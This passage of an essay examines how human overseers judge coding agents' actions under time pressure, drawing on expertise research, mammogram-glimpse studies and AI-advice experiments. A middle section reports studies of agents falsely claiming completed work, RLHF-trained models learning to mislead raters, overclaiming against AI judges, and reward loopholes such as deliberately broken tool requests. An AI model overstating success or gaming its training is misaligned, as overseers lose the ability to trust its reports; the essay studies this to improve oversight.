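Dismissing an odd sign is often correct, because instruments fail and people mishear. But Klein warns that people lose track of how much they have dismissed. Each new change to their story seems reasonable next to the last one, so they don't become suspicious as they usually would. Building a mental simulation also takes effort, and people become attached to the result. They tend to keep adjusting it until they have another story to replace it.

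An overseer could therefore count her excuses. If she has already told herself that an error is "probably just test data" and that the agent "must have renamed the file", a third excuse is a good reason to stop and look for a different explanation. She can also decide in advance what would prove her wrong. The commander who faced the F-4s believed the pilots were only harassing him, but he told his crew to watch for a sudden turn away, which a plane makes after releasing a missile. Similarly, before approving the command that empties the message queue, the developer could note that she expects about 40 waiting messages. If there are 3,000, she will find it harder to explain the number away.

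### Assuming that the plan has failed

Klein's premortem is a way to look for flaws in a plan before it begins. The planners imagine that they carried out the plan and that, months later, it has failed, and then they explain why. People who imagine a plan from start to finish usually hope to see it succeed, but in a premortem they have to treat its failure as a fact and work backward from it.

Klein designed the exercise because he suspected that people become too confident once they have a plan, especially if they lack experience. He writes that when he and his colleagues tested it, it seemed to reduce confidence in the original plan, as they had expected. Experiments in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood* (Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas, 1997) make such an effect plausible. How likely people thought a causal scenario was depended partly on whether they had generated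 one scenario or several.

Lowering overseers' confidence helps only if it falls more for bad plans than for good ones. If a premortem made them doubt every plan equally, they would catch more bad plans but also reject more good ones, which they could do without a premortem by refusing more often. A stronger test would give people a mix of sound plans and plans with known flaws, and count how many of each they rejected with and without a premortem.

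The method suits plan approval better than permission prompts, which come too often for it. Before accepting the agent's four-step outline, the developer could imagine that it is Monday and customers are complaining that they can't log in because their password reset emails never arrived. Looking for a cause, she would soon suspect the step that clears the queue, but only if she knew that password resets go through the same queue as order confirmations.

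### Imagining one command

Suppose the agent has edited four files in its first attempt to remove the duplicate call, and the tests fail. It asks to run `git reset --hard` to start again from a clean state. Git stores successive versions of a project, called commits. The command has three moving parts, about as many as Klein thinks people can manage. They are the branch, which marks the commit the developer is working from, the staging area, which holds changes for the next commit, and the files on her disk. As written here, the command leaves the branch where it is and makes the staging area and the tracked files match the latest commit.

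The developer imagines the four files returning to their last stored version and the agent starting again. Several facts determine whether she can trust what she imagines.

| What she must know | What she may wrongly imagine without it |
|---|---|
| The command resets every file that git tracks | Only the agent's four files will change |
| Which folder and branch the agent is using | The agent is working in a spare copy |
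| Which uncommitted changes exist, and who made them | All of them belong to the agent |
| Whether those changes exist anywhere else | She can get them back later |
| What the agent has changed outside these files | Everything will be as it was before the agent started |

The last row matters because git cannot undo a change to a database or recall an email.

Now suppose she knows all of this except that one of the uncommitted changes is hers. That morning she rewrote the template for the shop's receipts and forgot to commit it. She imagines each step correctly but starts from the wrong state, and the command will destroy her work along with the agent's. Imagining it again more slowly would give her the same answer, because neither the command nor the agent's explanation mentions the template. Running `git status` would list it. Once she sees it, she can easily imagine the loss and fix the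 action, either by committing the template first or by having the agent restore only its own four files.

How drastic a command looks is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. The longer command `git reset --hard HEAD~3` sounds much worse because it also removes the last three commits from the branch. But git normally keeps removed commits for some weeks, and a developer who knows where to look can recover them. Git has no copy of edits that she never staged or committed.

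A database migration, which changes how a database is organised, can be hard to imagine even for someone who knows all the facts. Suppose the agent plans to rename the column that holds customers' email addresses, then install a new version of the shop's program that uses the new name. Each step looks fine by itself, but between them the old program is still running and tries to use a column that no longer exists, so new orders fail. The database, the program and the flow of orders are all changing together. Someone who can imagine only one changing at a time will tend to picture the database change finishing and then the new program starting, and may miss the period in between when orders fail.

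Migrations also often repeat an operation over thousands of records, and people have trouble imagining repetition. *Kinematic mental simulations* describes research in which people worked out in their heads how to rearrange train cars. They had systematic difficulty producing procedures with loops, which repeat a set of steps. Many children solved the problems by saying that they would move a train and then do it "again…and again…and again". This is only indirect evidence about reading code, since the participants were inventing procedures, while an overseer follows one that the agent has written. But she may well take the same shortcut, imagining what the script does to the first order and assuming that it does the same to the rest. If the first order has an email address, she could miss that the script stops at order 8,112, with the migration half finished, because that customer ordered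 by telephone and never gave one.

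## When can a quick judgement be trusted?

A developer who pictures the migration running smoothly feels just as sure when she has forgotten the customer without an email address. She needs a test other than her own confidence for when a quick judgement is likely to be right. Kahneman and Klein (2009) developed one together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, after spending their careers on opposite sides of the question.

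### Two views of experts

Daniel Kahneman began as a psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he got to know each candidate and could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling came back with every new candidate, and he called it the illusion of validity. Around the same time, he read a book by Paul Meehl that reviewed about 20 comparisons of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did better. Kahneman went on to help found the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which uses experiments to study the mental shortcuts behind such errors.

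A study from 1970 suggests why the formulas are more accurate. Twenty-nine clinicians read the personality tests of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the researcher built a formula that imitated that person's judgements. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer for the same case.

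Besides the fire commanders, Gary Klein's colleagues studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Interviews about particular babies revealed the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed, though they had expected to disagree about a great deal. Each had been generalising from a different kind of work.

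### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. For the answer to be skilled, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably related to what is happening or what will happen next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

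An experienced fire commander's hunch that a burning building is about to collapse deserves respect, because the building probably gives some sign beforehand. A trader's hunch about a share price deserves much less, because the price already reflects any public information that could have predicted it. Cues can be valid without giving certainty. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but better play still wins more often over time.

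An answer comes to mind even when a condition for trusting a quick judgement isn't met. In Kahneman and Klein's example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Nearly everyone thinks of ten cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that the correct answer is five cents, but about half of the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did 90% at some less selective ones.

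A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. People's confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. An agent's plan, explanations and final summary usually agree, but this is weak evidence that they are correct because the same model wrote them all.

Where both conditions hold, people can be trained to match their confidence to their accuracy. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right.

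### Professions with and without real expertise

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different jobs. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. His review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

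Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Expertise can be partial even within what looks like a single subject. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can be expert at valuing a company, because that task is predictable, but nobody can reliably predict how its share price will change.

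Kahneman thinks this explains much overconfidence, because people who have earned authority in one task assume they have it in another. Klein is more interested in experts who notice that a case is unfamiliar and slow down. An overseer could do either. The developer may be excellent at reading database code and feel just as competent when she judges whether the agent ran the tests, although she has learned nothing about that from her years of working with databases.

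### Environments that teach the wrong lesson

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses the story of a New York physician to show how experience can build a false skill. In the early twentieth century, he was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues as part of his method, and his diagnoses were always right because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

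They compare the setting in which a person learns with the one in which the person applies the lesson. In a kind environment the two match, apart from random noise. In a wicked one they differ systematically because some outcomes are missing, the person's own actions have altered the outcomes, or the cases have changed. More experience may not help in a wicked environment, and it would have made the physician more confident with every patient.

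### Five judgements an overseer makes

The two conditions apply to individual judgements rather than whole jobs, so an overseer's quick judgement may be trustworthy on one question but not on another. The entries below are inferences from these conditions, not measurements of overseers.

| Judgement | Do valid cues exist? | Does feedback arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this command destructive? | Yes, in the command and its target, if she knows what the target holds | Fast if the loss is obvious; late or never if nobody misses the data |
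| Does it reach outside the permitted area? | Yes, if the full path or address is visible; a script can hide it | Seldom, because reading or copying a file breaks nothing |
| Does the plan match my request? | Yes, because she knows what she asked for | In part: a missing step shows in the result, a needless one may not |
| Is the finished work correct? | Few on the surface; better ones from running it | Soon for a crash; perhaps months later for a rare case |
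| Is the agent's account of itself true? | Few in the wording, unless it admits failure | Only if someone compares it with the record |

The first three judgements have good cues but patchy feedback. An overseer could become skilled at them, but ordinary work may not be enough to teach her. The last judgement is the hardest, and several studies from late 2026 measure how often it matters.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also collected cases in which an agent backed down after a user challenged a claim. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated success. In one, an agent repairing a database wrote that its change "ensures tables exist", but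 its routine discarded every instruction for creating them because each began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

That user had an easy way to check, but often there is none. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files that were well within what the models could read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In four out of five of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

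An agent's admission of failure seems to be much more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the agents' records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did. The numbers are small, but when time is short it seems sensible to accept an agent's admission that it didn't finish and use the time to check claims of completion.

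### What harmless approvals teach

In the invented example of 1,000 prompts, the overseer approved 939 actions, of which eight were bad. If half of the eight are ever discovered, she learns that she was wrong about roughly one approval in 235, and the rest, including four that did harm, look like good decisions. She learns even less from her refusals. A command she stops never runs, so she does not find out whether it would have done damage, but she sees at once that she has delayed the work.

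Hiring managers have the same difficulty. They see how the people they chose turn out but seldom hear about those they rejected, so they cannot tell whether their criteria work, as Larrick and Feiler note. Missing feedback can also make people too cautious. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad outcome and so never discover that it is usually fine. A developer who once lost a file to a cleanup script might refuse every such script afterwards.

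People can learn fairly quickly whether to trust an AI assistant if they see the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with an assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without those answers, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. People relied heavily on the assistant at first, and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors.

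An overseer who knows her own software has more to draw on than people puzzling over physics questions, and she may catch some errors unaided. But the experiment suggests that complacency alone doesn't explain people's trust, because similar participants were wary or trusting depending on whether anyone told them the answers.

### When the agent changes

Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose entrance test has always worked well. The local university then lowers its admission standards, and the manager, who doesn't know this, keeps making predictions based on earlier applicants. An overseer who has learned an agent's habits can make the same mistake when the developer replaces the agent's model.

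Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and can replace it with a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Most of these updates presumably change the model only slightly, but a switch to a different model can bring a large change. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna in 3 of 78. An overseer who had learned from the first model that silence probably meant a complete review would be badly misled by the second.

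This objection is weaker for lessons that hold across models. In the same tests, more than half of each model's incomplete reviews misled the reader, so the lesson that claims of completeness need checking would have held after a switch between any of the models. Hogarth and colleagues also accept that a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. An overseer uses such a pattern by expecting a model's habits to change with each new release and checking more closely for a while afterwards.

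### Agents trained on approval

The most serious doubt about quick judgements is that training may make the cues they depend on unreliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that score well. If the raters miss an error, the training rewards it. Enough of this training could leave only the errors that people don't notice.

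In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it wrote. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their work. In one of the story experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

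The result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that assigned the rewards saw none of the story. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the judge the full story, and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. They still accept the general concern that this kind of training can teach models to mislead people, and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour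 in real products.

Later studies support parts of the worry. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to please shoppers who could see a product's price but not its features. When one model had no information about the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed the product had it 21% of the time before training and 85% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims. The shoppers were in a similar position to an overseer who approves work before its effects are known. However, the models were far weaker than current agents, and the study did not test whether people could catch the false claims.

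The same thing can mislead automated judges. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against an AI judge with a list of criteria increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high marks. To measure the effect, the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and quote the passage that satisfied each criterion. An overseer can similarly ask an agent to quote a line from the test output instead of just saying that the tests passed.

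Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing from practice. They think real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, because users are trying to get something done and complain when it doesn't work. They also measure whether the agent's edits stay in the code, which reflects more than a first impression. Their training still had loopholes. The model learned to send broken requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded examples with broken requests. It also learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, which Cursor's staff caught by monitoring how often it edited code.

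These studies make it likely that training on approval can produce more false assurances when the approver cannot check. They give much weaker support to the claim that it makes errors harder for people to see, because the direct measurement comes from Wen and colleagues' flawed training runs. The high rates of false reporting in current agents do not establish whether training on approval has these effects, because Yang and Smyth and their colleagues did not compare the same models before and after such training.

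### What stays the same

Much of what an overseer judges does not depend on the agent. A command that deletes a folder does so whichever model proposed it, and training a model on approval cannot change what the command does. The overseer also knows which folder she has allowed the agent to use and what she asked it to do. Her skill at checking these things can stay useful across many models, as long as she reads the command itself and not only the agent's description of it.

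An overseer can also learn from other people's accidents. Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn collectively, and give the example of poisonous mushrooms, which few people have had to test for themselves. When a team shares its incidents, each member gets feedback that she would get only once in years from her own approvals. Deliberate training could provide it even faster.

Kahneman and Klein's account also gives a reason to treat a sense that something is odd differently from a sense of confidence. Experts can be good at noticing when something in the world breaks a pattern, but feeling sure involves judging the quality of their own intuition, which people do badly. An experienced overseer who thinks "that's strange" therefore has a fair reason to stop, even if she can't yet say what is wrong. Her sense that something looks fine is much weaker evidence if she has never had feedback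 on that kind of judgement.

### Whether software should judge instead

Kahneman and Klein never fully agreed about replacing human judgement with algorithms, but both accept that algorithms have a clear advantage in two situations. Algorithms can find faint regularities when cues are weak, and apply them consistently. They also do better when cues are almost perfect, because people's attention occasionally lapses, which is why automatic trains carry passengers around airports. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, algorithms did better than people in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8.

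Checking whether a file path lies outside a permitted folder can be automated, like running airport trains. A rule can do it correctly every time, while a person on her eightieth prompt of the day may not. Spotting the rare bad action among many harmless ones is more like approving personal loans. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should take over that task because few borrowers default and the signs are faint.

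Kahneman and Klein also agree that an algorithm needs, among other things, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Coding agents supply plenty of cases, but the agents change often, and "harm" is harder to measure than a missed payment. When people resist an algorithm or it works worse than planned, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see a reason to doubt the method.

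Yang and colleagues' detector for false work reports supports Kahneman's position. It uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions, and it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. An overseer with only a few seconds cannot read that record. However, the study did not include human judges, and showing how much better software does would require testing both on the same cases.

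Klein's doubts are about what happens after an algorithm takes over a judgement. Both men hold that people must keep supervising the algorithm in case it fails or conditions change, but they cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A developer whose software screens every command will see fewer bad ones herself, so she will have less chance to learn to recognise them.

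## What can a person verify in seconds?

Even an overseer with years of practice and good feedback may need a minute for a check when she has only three seconds to answer a permission prompt. The most precise measurements of what experts can see at a glance come from studies of radiologists. Some radiologists report that a mammogram can look bad as soon as it appears, before they have found anything wrong in it.

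### Half a second with a mammogram

*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, by Evans, Haygood and colleagues, reports four experiments with 49 breast radiologists to find out what lies behind this feeling. The 14 in the first experiment had practised for 19 years on average, and each had read thousands of cases in the previous year. On each of 120 trials, they saw a pair of mammograms for half a second and then a blank outline of the breasts. They clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that there was one. Half of the cases contained a cancer. The researchers left out obvious cancers because radiologists would be expected to notice a bright white spot in half a second.

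They scored the ratings by sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well a person can tell bad cases from harmless ones, whatever their readiness to say that something is wrong:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. An overseer who stops 60% of bad actions and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.9.

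When both images came from the same woman, the radiologists' average d′ was 1.14. With that score, someone who made both kinds of error equally often would catch 72% of the cancers and raise a false alarm for 28% of the healthy women. One of the researchers told the radio station WBUR (2016) that the radiologists were right about 75% of the time. But they could not say where the cancer was. Their clicks hit it 21% of the time, and random clicks would have hit it 18%.

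The later experiments suggest that the radiologists were responding to the texture of the whole breast. When radiologists saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, they could still distinguish it from a healthy woman's breast, with a d′ of 0.59. Blurring the fine detail cut their score to 0.26, while removing the coarse shapes hardly changed it. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) found a slight ability even with older mammograms from women whose cancer was discovered only at a later screening. An overseer with a comparable skill might sense that a screenful of changes was odd without being able to identify the line that made it so.

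A d′ of 1.14 is far above chance but too low for a good screening programme. Evans and colleagues cite figures for North America showing that about 0.3% of screened women have breast cancer, and that radiologists miss 20% to 30% of the cancers and call back about 10% of all the women for further tests. The table applies those rates to 10,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer. The two rows for glimpses are calculated from the d′ of 1.14.

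| | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 21 to 24 | 6 to 9 | about 980 |
| Glimpse, both errors equally likely | 21 or 22 | 8 or 9 | about 2,830 |
| Glimpse, as few false alarms as ordinary screening | 13 | 17 | about 980 |

Evans and colleagues call the signal from a glimpse "nowhere near definitive". Radiologists who relied on it would have to call back nearly three times as many healthy women or miss more than half of the cancers. The experiment used only subtle cancers, which makes a glimpse look slightly less useful than it is. However, half of the cases were abnormal, which probably makes it look more useful, because people behave differently when abnormal cases are rare.

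### An alarm means more than its absence

The replication *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023) had 39 experienced readers rate 160 mammograms after seeing each for half a second, then rate the same images again about seven weeks later. The cancers were hard to detect, and one of two radiologists had missed each of them at the original screening. Given one cancer and one normal image, the readers would have rated the cancer as more suspicious about 73% of the time.

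When rating single images, only 13 of the 39 readers met the usual minimum standard for agreement between their own two rounds of ratings. But the average ratings of all 39 agreed almost perfectly between rounds. The images therefore seem to contain a signal that each reader picks up only some of the time. Several colleagues' first impressions of a risky plan could likewise be more reliable than one person's, though the study did not test small groups.

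Of the 160 images, 40 showed cancer, 40 were normal and 80 were older images from women who later developed cancer. A random 20 would contain about five cancers and five normal images. The 20 images that a reader found most suspicious included on average 11 cancers and two normal images. The 20 that looked least suspicious included five cancers and four normal images, about what chance would give. A strong sense that something was wrong was therefore good evidence, but the lack of one was almost uninformative, and Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists who lack that sense to keep searching. This supports Kahneman and Klein's distinction between a sense of oddness and a sense of confidence.

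Emergency department doctors do somewhat better from a brief look, though they have more information. In *Accuracy of ‘My Gut Feeling’* (Cabrera, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), doctors were given a patient's main complaint and vital signs, observed the patient briefly, and judged how ill the patient was. In 662 judgements, they recognised 74% of the seriously ill patients and wrongly judged 17% of the others to be seriously ill, a d′ of about 1.6.

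Part of the skill may develop quickly. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical background did better than chance on half-second views of tissue samples after brief training. Better than chance is a low standard, however, so this result doesn't show that brief training can produce experts.

### What more time adds

Half a second gives a d′ of about 1, and about five more seconds added little or no accuracy in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021). In this study, 16 radiologists saw mammograms for half a second and 11 others looked for as long as they liked. The 11 were asked to give a first impression without searching the image, and they took 5.5 seconds on average. Their d′ was somewhat higher, but a second measure of accuracy showed no clear difference.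 The groups were small and saw partly different images. A third group, students without medical training, did no better than chance even with unlimited time.

Radiologists are more accurate when they can search the image. Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9 for radiologists who examined mammograms freely. For chest X-rays, d′ rose from 1.0 after a fifth of a second to 2.5 in free viewing. Careful reading took an average of 33 seconds a case in one laboratory study and more than two minutes in routine screening. The first impression probably helps to direct this search. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an experiment in which radiologists' eyes landed on two-thirds of breast cancers within the first second, though they still had to decide what they were seeing.

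Psychologists often describe the growth of accuracy with time by a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t above δ

Before δ, d′ is 0. The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time the person has, in seconds.
- δ (delta) is the delay before she has taken in anything useful.
- β (beta) is how fast her accuracy rises after that.
- λ (lambda) is the ceiling, the best d′ she can reach with the information in front of her, however long she looks.
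- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Suppose an overseer needs one second to take in anything useful, so δ is 1. She sees an unfamiliar command whose target is on the screen, for which λ is 2.5 and β is 0.1. After ten seconds, t − δ is 9 and e^(−0.9) is about 0.41, so her d′ is 2.5 × 0.59, or about 1.48. If she stops 5% of harmless actions, the z of her false-alarm rate is −1.64. The z of her catch rate is then 1.48 − 1.64, or −0.16, so she catches 44% of bad actions.

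The table repeats this calculation for three situations with illustrative numbers, including a false-alarm rate of 5% in each. Someone who stopped 5% of actions at random would also catch 5% of the bad ones.

| Share of bad actions caught | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar command, target shown (λ = 2.5, β = 1) | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar command, target shown (λ = 2.5, β = 0.1) | 8% | 44% | 80% |
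| Unfamiliar command, target not shown (λ = 0.5, β = 0.1) | 6% | 9% | 13% |

With the familiar command, the overseer gains nothing after the first ten seconds. With the unfamiliar one, she keeps gaining for about half a minute. With the hidden target, even a full minute reading the prompt barely helps, because the prompt doesn't contain the facts she needs. She would do better to spend ten seconds finding out where the command points, which would raise the limit on how well she can judge it. More time therefore helps much only when the overseer has the evidence and has not finished reading it.

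The curve is a considerable simplification. An overseer who opens a file or lists a queue learns something all at once, so her accuracy should rise in jumps. The radiologists' results also look more like two curves than one: one for a first impression, whose accuracy levels off within a second, and one for a search that starts from there.

People don't always use all the time they have. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. A deadline can lower that threshold, so the person decides sooner and on less evidence.

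### How much text fits into a few seconds

A radiologist can respond to a whole mammogram at once, but an overseer has to read a command, a plan or a page of code in order. At 240 words a minute, she reads 12 words in three seconds, 40 in ten and 120 in thirty. A permission prompt with a one-line command and two sentences of explanation may run to 50 words. In three seconds she can read the command or part of the explanation, but not both.

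Commands also take longer to check than prose, since a single character can matter. The command `rm -rf logs/*` deletes the contents of the `logs` folder. With one stray space, it becomes `rm -rf logs /*`, which deletes the folder itself and then tries to delete everything else on the computer. A person reading at normal speed recognizes words by their general look and context, and could easily mistake the second command for the first.

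Checking code is slower still. Guidelines based on studies of code inspection usually recommend carefully reviewing no more than a few hundred lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 12 seconds on each line. A coding agent can write 600 lines in a few minutes. If the agent fixing the duplicate order confirmations changes that many, including new tests, the developer would need two hours to review them properly, and in 30 seconds she would get through two or three lines.

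Few reviewers read every line with equal care. In half a minute, she could skim the names of the changed files and notice that a fix to the order emails also changed the payment code. This is a useful check on which files the agent changed, but it can't establish whether the 600 lines are right. She can also ask for smaller changes, since a 20-line fix takes four minutes to review at the same rate.

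### AI advice under time limits

A permission prompt also differs from a mammogram in that the overseer sees a proposed answer before she has thought about the question. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged an AI system's advice under time pressure. The results seem contradictory at first. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In one by Cao and colleagues, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to change their answer to the AI's.

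In both cases, people in a hurry stayed closer to whatever came first. An overseer usually sees the agent's proposal first, so time pressure should make her more likely to approve it. If she forms her own idea before reading the proposal, the same tendency may help her keep to her own judgment. But this takes longer. In a third experiment, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure who saw the advice first answered faster and about as accurately. None of the three studies used experts.

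Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems 12 simulated cases of injured children. Each case was a spoken report that lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a screen collected the important findings during the report, and in half of the cases it also showed a recommendation at the end. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

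The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with findings and recommendations as with no support, while findings alone made no significant difference. The recommendations cannot explain all of the improvement. Clinicians who settled on their final answer before the report ended, when no recommendation had yet appeared, were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 56% of the time in the cases without support. The findings don't explain this gap either, since these clinicians were right 55% of the time with findings alone, so some of the gain may be chance.

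The timing of the answers matters more for oversight. The clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination, and they later changed only 11% of their first answers. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before it appeared. They often did not use the full time limit of about two minutes. Deciding early may also have protected them from wrong recommendations. Of the 71 times that a clinician was still on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared, the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one afterward only twice.

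In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system that was badly off on about half of the images. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. They relied more on the AI's estimates when they had a time limit, though their own earlier estimates still influenced their answers slightly more.

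The AI improved participants' accuracy overall and offset some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. But in about 7% of the estimates made with the AI, participants moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, so some of the reversals may be due to ordinary inconsistency, which was considerable among the mammogram readers. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

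Both studies suggest that skilled people under time pressure can benefit from advice that is mostly good. But an overseer's job is to catch the cases where the advice is bad, and she can catch fewer of them even as average accuracy rises.

Taking longer does not necessarily help people separate good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who spent longer on a decision rejected more of an AI's wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. Participants chose how long to take, so doubt may have caused the delay, and those who took longer may have been more inclined to reject any recommendation. But *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in research on news headlines, more deliberation has made people better at telling false ones from true ones.

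How overseers use the time they have may matter a lot. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when the AI explained them, but much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not improve. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down the most. An overseer who spends 30 seconds reading an agent's argument for a command may become more convinced without being better informed. She would learn more by using that time to check the command's target.

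Stress affects some checks more than others. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. An overseer may likewise keep up a short, fixed habit, such as always reading the target of a command first, when she is too stressed for more open-ended checks.

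Time limits on approving agents' actions are still largely unstudied. In one of the closest experiments, *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The experiment was meant to validate a measure of how much people rely on AI, on the assumption that people with less time would rely on it more. It covered whole projects rather than single approvals, and the paper does not report how often people caught bad actions. The medical studies did set time limits on judgments, but the participants were judging images or patients, which they had trained for years to do. Estimates of what an overseer can check in three or thirty seconds therefore still rest mostly on inference.

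### A graded list of checks

The list below assumes the overseer knows her system well. The times are rough, and a good display can make some of the slower checks much faster.

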